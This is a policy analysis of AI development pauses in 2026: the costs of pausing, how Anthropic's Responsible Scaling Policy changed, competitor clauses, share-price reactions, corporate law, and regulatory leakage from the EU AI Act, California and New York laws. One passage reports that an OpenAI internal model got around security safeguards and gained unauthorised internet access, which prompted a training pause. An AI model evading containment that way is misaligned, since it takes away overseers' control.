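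A rough calculation shows how much the length of a pause matters. Suppose all growth depends on new models, and a pause delays every later model by the length of the pause. After a six-month pause, for example, revenue on any date would be what it would have been six months earlier without the pause. The table gives the shortfall for three growth rates, the first of which is Anthropic's in the year to mid-2026.

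| Revenue growth without a pause | Six-week pause | Six-month pause | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 14-fold a year | 26% | 73% | 93% |
| Doubling every year | 8% | 29% | 50% |
| 20% a year | 2% | 9% | 17% |

These figures leave out growth from selling existing models to more people, which makes them too high, and customers who switch to a rival and never return, which makes them too low. Growth of 14-fold is also unlikely to continue. But the table suggests that a company that doubles its revenue every year could absorb a six-week pause, while pausing alone for a year might well leave it unable to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. It could sell some of that computing power by running its ageing models for customers, as long as they still wanted them.

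The effect on staff is less clear. Researchers who want to build the most capable model may leave a company that stops. But restraint can also attract people. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. A lack of restraint can also drive people away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

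Amodei adds that a company loses influence if it falls behind. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes others to adopt them. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

One reply is that a business that can't pay for safety has no right to stay in business. A drug company that can't afford clinical trials can't sell the drug untested, and its investors bear the loss. Representative Casar made a similar comparison with other industries when he defended his bill. This is a good answer to a company that cites its own survival as a reason for the public to accept more danger.

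The comparison with drug regulation doesn't fully answer the companies, because a drug regulator makes every manufacturer run trials, so the careful ones aren't undercut. An AI company that stops alone has no such protection, and if it fails, its customers, chips and researchers may go to a developer that takes more risks. This is a reason to think that stopping alone would do little good, provided the company really is more careful than whoever would replace it, but it doesn't show that the company is entitled to carry on.

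### The rise and fall of a promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, is the best-documented attempt by a frontier company to bind itself. Anthropic published it in September 2023, when its models could do little except chat. If a model passed a set capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause scaling or delay new models until the safeguards caught up.

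The promise had exceptions from the beginning. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version extended the exceptions to ordinary competition. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, on the grounds that its own models would then add little risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

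Until 2026 the policy was affordable. Announcing version 3.0 on February 24, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025, alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These safeguards included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. This counts against the claim that any unilateral limit ruins an AI business, although the safeguards limited how the company deployed its models and never required it to stop training for long.

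Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its tests could no longer show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped, in what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate". Third, the policy's higher levels included requirements that were "very hard to meet unilaterally". Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

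The last of these is a strong reason to change some of the requirements, because a company can't reach a standard of security that nobody knows how to reach. But a pledge to pause is meant for this case. If the safeguards for a dangerous model are impossible, the 2023 policy implies that Anthropic should not build the model yet. Anthropic said that writing easy definitions for the higher levels would undermine the spirit of the policy, and it adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments" instead. Its announcement doesn't mention the pledge to pause.

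Uncertainty about the tests is a weaker reason. Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards in ambiguous cases, as a cautious company would. It complained that ambiguous results don't persuade other companies or governments. That is a problem for a policy meant to start collective action, but it doesn't stop a company from restraining itself.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress toward the goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". Outsiders learn more than under the old policy about how safe Anthropic thinks its models are, but the company has promised less about what it will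 do if they are not safe enough.

Under an appendix on competitors, Anthropic keeps a narrower duty to delay. If it has a significant lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commits Anthropic to the surgical pause, in which a leader saves its lead for the most dangerous moment. The duty ends when the lead runs out, so Anthropic has no duty to stop in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

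The duty may matter very little. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. And a company that may stop only when it leads has another reason to get ahead, so the duty could speed up the race before slowing it down.

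Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels it considered impossible, so the history does not show that competition forced it to abandon its pledge. It does show how little a voluntary pledge binds the company that makes it. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. An unconditional promise to pause would have been most useful at about that point.

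### Clauses about competitors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two largest American rivals also allow themselves to respond to what other developers do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards in an area of risk if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI may do this only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

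Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, is looser than OpenAI's clause. The company describes certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only one developer adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It does not name an event that would trigger a change or promise to announce a change, so outsiders have less to check than they do with OpenAI's clause.

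All these clauses rest on the idea that a company's safeguards matter less once someone else offers the same dangerous capability without them. This is reasonable for misuse, since a terrorist who can download an unprotected model has no need to trick a protected one. The idea is a poor argument when the risk is losing control of AI, because a second careless laboratory adds to the danger. Anthropic's 2024 exception and Google DeepMind's clause don't distinguish between the two cases. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could distinguish between them if the company applied it strictly.

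The clauses also let the least careful developer influence everybody's standards. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival that provoked the change, but it could still become far less protective than before.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies did slow down alone several times in 2026, for periods of between twelve days and a few months.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What continued |
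|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | General release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview | Internal use and access for selected partners |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Other training and sales |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of released models |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Sales and research with existing models |
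| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Internal use |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors, for 14 days | Research with older models, and safety work |

In April, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to everyone and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company that holds back a release loses sales but little of its research lead. Pausing training would use up that lead without affecting current sales.

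We can't know what Anthropic would have earned from an earlier release, but its revenue grew almost 14-fold in the same half-year, so the restriction did not threaten its survival. The company also survived when the White House then took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market for about two weeks in June.

OpenAI paused training after failures of containment. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own training, and on August 18, after the break-in, it announced that it would stop some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Lotz reports that in September an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for twelve days. In its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company wrote that frontier training now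 runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI was still one of the three companies with the strongest public models in December, so these pauses did not make it uncompetitive. The pauses were also the easiest kind to justify to investors, because a company whose models are breaking out of their test environments has commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair them, whatever its rivals do.

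Anthropic's delay of November 30 was different because, by Amodei's account, no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic postponed pre-training "by at least six weeks, from November to January" because it had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it then had. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

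Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which delayed some launches. This pause is separate from the delay in pre-training, although Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, treats the release pause as the main news. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. It also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

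In Irving's terms, this is a narrow pause. It covers one large training run and leaves Anthropic free to look for better methods, continue the later stages of training on existing models, and use those models in research. Anthropic also went further than its own policy clearly required. Ten days earlier, Anthropic (2026) had announced that it had completed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $94 billion. A six-week delay is much easier to finance just after raising that much money.

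### What the rise in Anthropic's shares shows

When the market opened on November 30, Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7%, according to Nolan. This seemed to refute the companies' warning, because investors were paying more for the shares in response to news that Anthropic would delay its next product.

They had also heard rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to defeat a widely used form of encryption, and on Monday Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement on the subject. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, thought the rumours were a particularly important cause of the rise. The South Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등* ("They say they'll slow AI development, and the share price soars"), instead credited the company's emphasis on safety. We can't tell from the price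 alone which of them was right.

The shares were also already recovering before Amodei's essay appeared. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day of trading. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week but rose about 11% on Friday, November 27, before the essay was published. On Monday they finished at $106.45, up 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.45%, according to *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026). More than half of Monday's gain therefore came after the opening jump that the headlines attributed to the delay.

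Other AI companies rose too. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) compares Anthropic's weekly gain with gains of 23% at CoreWeave and 18% at Nebius, which sell computing power to AI developers. Neither company had promised to delay anything. They aren't close substitutes for Anthropic, but their gains suggest that a good part of its rally reflected a change of mood about AI in general.

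On Monday evening the encryption news turned out to be modest. Anthropic's unreleased models had found a theoretical shortcut in standards designed to resist future quantum computers, according to Betz's *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits* (2026). If the rumour had been the only reason for the rise in the share price, we might expect the price to have fallen back, but it was $109.92 on Wednesday afternoon and reached a record of $123.18 on Thursday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The safety plan could therefore have been a cause, but so could newer developments. The German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) points to Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100, which obliges funds that track the index to buy its shares.

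Even if the essay caused the entire opening rise, that would be weak evidence about the long-run cost of restraint. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, and a six-week delay affects only a small part of that. The essay also called for Congress to slow Anthropic's rivals. An investor who thought such a law likely could have bought the shares because of the joint limits, despite disliking the unilateral one. Another might have bought them after concluding that only a company confident of its lead would volunteer to wait. To measure the cost of going alone, we would need to see what happens to a company's customers and share price when it keeps waiting after a rival has released something better. That had not happened by early December.

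### Directors, shareholders and contracts

The law generally does not require directors to maximise profit, so it would not usually prevent a listed company from pausing. This is especially true of Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of others whom its conduct materially affects. Courts will generally uphold an informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A shareholder can sue over how directors struck the balance only with a large enough holding, which for a listed company means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

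This status protects directors who decide to slow down but does not require them to. Members of the public whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. The directors could also decide that staying at the frontier best serves the public benefit, which is roughly what Amodei believes. In 2023 Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to elect a majority of the board over time, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust makes it harder for impatient shareholders to replace the directors, but the trustees may share the view that Anthropic does more good by staying ahead.

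OpenAI has a stricter rule on paper. When it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, but its founders control most of the votes. Directors of ordinary corporations can also accept a short-term loss if they reasonably think it will help the company in the long run, and avoiding a catastrophe would surely qualify.

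Contracts are the more serious constraint. A supplier of computing power can demand payment whatever a company's charter says about the public benefit. Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion equal more than 27 years of revenue at its first-half rate. A separate agreement with SpaceX, which owns a competing laboratory, covers spending of up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic signed these agreements because it expected to grow very fast. Each one makes a long pause harder to survive, so if the company can't afford to stop, that is partly a result of its own earlier decisions. A company that wanted to keep the option of pausing could negotiate the right to postpone deliveries or resell capacity.

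Listing the shares also gives the people who own them a personal reason to oppose a pause. The wealth of employees who own shares rises and falls daily with the price, and many early holders will be free to sell when lock-up agreements expire after 180 days. Moadel notes that Anthropic's chief financial officer has already sold $75 million of stock. These people can still support a pause, but they can now easily calculate how much money they might lose from one.

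### Too short, or only for show

Many people who want AI to slow down were unimpressed by the November announcement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that the plan is a step in the right direction but that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No company has a lead that long. On this view, a single company can slow down for far less time than safety requires, and the group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

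The philosopher and mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the number of days, he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes that it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, six of them would add only 84 days.

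The actual delay would be shorter still, since researchers can keep using older models. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one does, waiting *w* days to use it delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days. A 14-day wait therefore delays progress by 7 days if the model doubles the speed of research, and by a little over 2 days if it speeds up research by a fifth. At the 90-day limit that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, the delays would be 45 and 15 days. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it, which it would have to do to slow progress much. Two weeks also gives safety staff time to examine a model before it helps to build the next one, and this may matter more than the delay.

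Others suspect that the company's caution is marketing. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global pause in June, The Executive Brief reported criticism that included the charge that the company was providing cover for its share offering. After the employees' open letter in July, The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed virtue signalling among the complaints and observed that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could in theory stop itself. That second complaint applies less to the November announcement, in which Anthropic did stop some of its own work. But the announcement came at a useful time for the company. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days before Anthropic's market debut that it was not a safe AI laboratory.

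Restraint can be sincere and still bring good publicity, so it is more useful to ask how much the company gave up. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, above all moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A company that wanted only favourable headlines could have announced the delay and kept its senior model builders where they were. Those people are scarce, and their absence may slow Anthropic for much longer than six weeks.

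The delay itself is harder to judge, because only Anthropic knew whether it would otherwise have been ready to train in November. Large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or unfinished data, and Anthropic announced this delay after it had begun. The evaluators it has admitted could check its internal records and publish what they find. A delay announced in advance, with written conditions for resuming, would be easier to believe, as would one extended in January after a competitor had pulled ahead.

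## Whether AI work moves away from a jurisdiction that restricts it

Developers bound by a government's restriction may disagree with it and take their work somewhere else. The government then loses jobs and tax revenue, and AI development may be no slower or safer than before. This doesn't apply to a company that stops training by its own choice, since it has no reason to move. Foreign rivals catching up during a restriction is a separate problem, because it can happen without anybody moving.

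### Moving the work or losing the customers

Whether developers move depends mostly on how much moving would save them. Suppose obeying a rule would cost a company $2 billion a year, moving its work abroad would cost $500 million a year, and it earns $5 billion a year in profit from customers in the territory. Under a location rule, which binds only those who develop AI inside the territory, the company saves $1.5 billion a year by moving and keeps its customers. Under a market-access rule, which binds anyone who sells there, moving saves nothing. The company could avoid the rule only by no longer selling in the territory, which would give up $5 billion a year to save $2 billion, so it obeys.

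The same comparison limits what a government can require in exchange for market access. If a government required the company to stop training worldwide before it could sell in that country, complying might cost the company $20 billion a year, and it would do better to leave the market. A middle-sized country can probably use market access to get companies to run safety tests, but not to pause training globally.

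Companies can also try to treat one market differently. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that a large market's rules spread abroad only when companies find it impractical to keep a separate product for that market. Developers usually train one model for the whole world, so a rule about how they train it is hard to confine to one place. They can more easily confine a rule about what the model may do for its users, by switching off a feature or delaying a release in that market.

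### The laws now in force or on their way

The main laws on frontier models mostly follow the market-access pattern, while limits on data centres are location rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU | Documentation and, for the largest models, testing, security and incident reports | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
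| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, wherever they train | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers whose models have a link to New York | Similar to California's law | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | Builders of data centres of 50 megawatts or more in the state | A wait of up to a year for environmental permits | In force since July 2026 |
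| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | Builders of data centres of 20 megawatts or more in the state | A year without new environmental permits | Through the legislature, but unsigned |

The EU AI Act applies to a company in San Francisco as much as to one in Paris if it offers its model to Europeans. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models begin at about 10^25 training operations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but those rules have little to do with frontier training. The Act's exemption for research and development before a model reaches the market is a more important gap, because a model that a company keeps for its own research may never reach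 the market.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. It defines a frontier developer as one that has used more than 10^26 operations for training, and the definition doesn't mention where the computers are. Moving them to Nevada would therefore not exempt a company that still did business in California.

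New York nearly adopted a stronger market-access rule that could have kept a model off sale. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), the RAISE bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model in New York if that created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would change it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it closer to California's law, which has no such deployment ban, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They also let the state's financial regulator write detailed rules.

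National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says the final law covers developers with $500 million in revenue, and AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* quotes the law as applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A company that moved its researchers out of the state but kept its customers there would still have to comply. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a third enacted law on AI developers, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The California and New York laws are hard to escape, but developers have little reason to try because neither law limits how fast they may develop AI.

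#### New York's data-centre moratorium

A state can stop data centres more easily than any other part of AI development, because nobody can build one without permits and a supply of electricity. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on them. Her order pauses the state's review of incomplete permit applications for data centres that can draw at least 50 megawatts while officials study their environmental effects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. In September she announced safety and reporting duties for the companies that build and run data centres, according to Hallum's (2026) *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*.

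New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. For a year, the state could not issue environmental permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more under the bill. Projects already under construction would be exempt, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

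Six months later the bill is still not law. On December 2 it was on its way to the governor, and supporters were rallying for her to sign it, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. She often leaves large or controversial bills until late in the year, as Hughes (2026) noted in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, so the delay is little indication of what she will do. News From The States reported that, before signing her own order, she had said such decisions belonged to municipalities.

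Maine came close to enacting a moratorium first, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

### Leakage and its arithmetic

Leakage is the share of restricted activity that reappears somewhere else. If a restriction removes 100 units of AI work from a territory, and 60 units appear elsewhere because of it, leakage is 60% and the world has 40 fewer units. Work that foreign developers would have done anyway doesn't count as leakage.

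A restriction with 60% leakage still reduces the total amount of AI work, but it can increase total risk. Suppose 100 units of work stop at home and 60 of them move abroad. Each unit carried one unit of risk at home but carries two abroad, perhaps because the government there requires no safety testing. The restriction then removes 100 units of risk at home and adds 60 × 2 = 120 abroad, so total risk rises by 20. In general, if *L* is leakage and *r* is the risk of a relocated unit compared with the same unit at home, each unit removed at home lowers total risk by 1 − *Lr*, so total risk rises whenever *Lr* is greater than 1.

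| Leakage | Relocated work half as risky | Equally risky | Twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −90 | −80 | −60 |
| 60% | −70 | −40 | +20 |
| 100% | −50 | 0 | +100 |

Each number is the change in total risk when a restriction removes 100 units of work, each of which carried one unit of risk. Opponents of restrictions are usually thinking of the bottom right corner, while supporters are usually thinking of the top row. With leakage of 20%, relocated work would have to become more than five times as risky for the restriction to increase total risk.

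A frontier model depends on one large training run, which may need only 60 of a company's 100 units of computing power. If the company moves that run abroad and gives up the other 40 units, leakage is 60%, but it still produces the dangerous model, delayed by however long the move took. For the most capable models, the total amount of work that moves therefore matters less than whether any single developer can move enough to train one.

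#### Where New York's data centres would go

The New York governor's order stopped $10 billion of data centre development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That figure does not subtract any projects that reappear in other states. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* reports that data centres had requested nearly 12 gigawatts from the state's grid as of May 2026, but developers often request connections in several places and build in one.

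Leakage here depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, a company will install the chips it meant for New York in Ohio or Texas, and leakage will be close to 100%. If the country has more chips than its powered buildings can hold, each site that New York refuses is harder to replace, and some work will have to wait. A model trained in Ohio is as dangerous as one trained in New York, so *r* is about 1, and a moratorium that leaks completely leaves total risk unchanged.

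Some work can avoid the restriction without leaving the state. The company DataBank wants to expand a data centre in Rockland County by 15 megawatts. Its lawyer said the order does not apply because the whole site would stay under 50 megawatts, the Rockland County Business Journal reported. The legislature's threshold of 20 megawatts would exempt fewer sites.

Unions and Republicans objected that the bill would send data centres elsewhere and that they would stay away even after the moratorium ended (Roy, 2026, *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers*). This is a reasonable worry about jobs, and if it is right, the moratorium will hardly slow AI. But slowing AI was never its main purpose. State Senator Liz Krueger, who introduced an earlier bill for a three-year moratorium, feared a bubble that would "leave New York utility customers footing a huge bill" (PYMNTS, 2026, *New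 York Becomes Sixth State to Propose Moratorium on Data Center Construction*). A data centre that moves to Texas takes its demand for electricity with it, so relocation would serve her purpose.

Singapore's experience suggests that work can move quickly to a neighbour. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, largely because of the electricity they used, and began approving a few again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,000 in 2024, including projects still in planning or under construction. Cheap land and the worldwide AI boom would have brought some of that growth anyway, so the figures don't show how much work moved because of Singapore's restrictions.

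### What companies did after threatening to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year and in 2025 signed the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act.

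Altman's remark was a poor forecast, but it may have helped OpenAI bargain. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the draft law, and that some of the changes it wanted had appeared in the Parliament's text. Since OpenAI stayed under a different version from the one Altman had complained about, we can't tell what it would have done under the original.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta did not have to move any development, because it was already building the models elsewhere. A company that finds a market-access rule too burdensome will probably withhold its product from that market rather than relocate its laboratory.

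California's SB 1047 provoked the most explicit warnings in the United States that AI work would move away. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, its most disputed provisions made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and required cloud companies to monitor customers who were developing AI. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense because the bill was not limited to companies headquartered in California.

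Wiener was right that moving a headquarters to Texas would not have helped a company that kept its Californian customers. A company might still have decided that some models were not worth releasing in California because of the liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so companies never faced that decision.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the liability provisions, and Anthropic endorsed it. Eleven months after it took effect, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still have their headquarters in California, and no frontier developer appears to have left because of the law. The RAISE Act's duties don't begin until January, so no developer can yet have left to avoid them. The closest case to a departure is xAI, which was based in Palo Alto and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. But Elon Musk had announced SpaceX's move to Texas in 2024, before SB 53 existed,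 and blamed a California law about schoolchildren's gender identity.

This record shows that a company will accept a requirement to publish a safety plan, which costs almost nothing compared with a training run. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same company would stay in a state that ordered it to stop training.

Developers who dislike a state's law have also sued rather than moved. xAI challenged a different Californian law, which requires AI companies to disclose what their training data includes. A district court refused to suspend the law, and California has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In Colorado, xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a weaker law based on notices to consumers,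 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A legislature that worries only about companies leaving may therefore overlook lawsuits, which are more likely to make its law fail.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured how much AI work leaves a jurisdiction that limits frontier training, because no government has imposed such a limit for long enough. The closest evidence comes from climate policy, a privacy law and a ban on using an AI product.

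#### Italy's block on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers' hourly output in Italy and other European countries before and after the block, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose sharply, as did the use of Tor, which hides a user's location.

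A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, makes the fall in output less certain. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that people evaded the block is consistent with both versions.

The Italian study is a poor guide to how easily frontier training would escape a restriction. An individual can appear to be in another country with a cheap VPN subscription, but a developer can't disguise the location of a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. The study is more relevant to a ban on selling a model, which customers would evade if the developer kept selling it in a neighbouring country. OpenAI's own response, which matters more here, was to add privacy notices and a check on users' ages, after which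 the authority let it return. A single country with a market of 59 million people changed what the company did, but the changes were small.

#### Venture investment after the EU's data protection law

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. In the first version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), they found that, relative to American deals, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%.

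Some of this may be leakage, but the comparison can't show how much. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals. If ten move from Europe to America, leakage is 100%. Europe then has 90 deals and America 110, so European deals have fallen by 18% relative to American ones, although Europe has lost only 10%. If instead 18 European deals don't happen at all and America stays at 100, leakage is zero, but the relative fall is still 18%.

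The law also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so it largely regulates access to the EU market, but European companies still seem to have lost investment. A likely reason is that a young European company depends on European customers, while an American one can delay selling to them. That would matter to a start-up deciding where to begin, but frontier developers already sell worldwide and can easily afford lawyers. The study also covers only the first few months, when investors were still unsure how regulators would apply the law.

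#### Carbon leakage

Economists have studied leakage longest in climate policy, where a country that taxes emissions may drive its steel and cement makers abroad. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) collected 25 studies that simulate such policies, and most estimated leakage between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. When the simulated country also charged importers for the carbon in their goods, the average fell to 6%. Both averages come from models, but they support the argument in this section's first example, because a border charge turns a location rule into something close to a market-access rule.

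Studies of how companies have responded to carbon markets differ on whether they move their emissions elsewhere. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed the emissions of 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had pushed emissions out of Europe. But the carbon price was low for much of that time, and the EU gave exposed industries free permits. Söhnke Bartram, Kewei Hou and Sehoon Kim (2022) studied California's carbon market using data on individual American plants. They found that only companies that were short of money moved production and emissions to underused plants in other states, and that these companies' total emissions rose.

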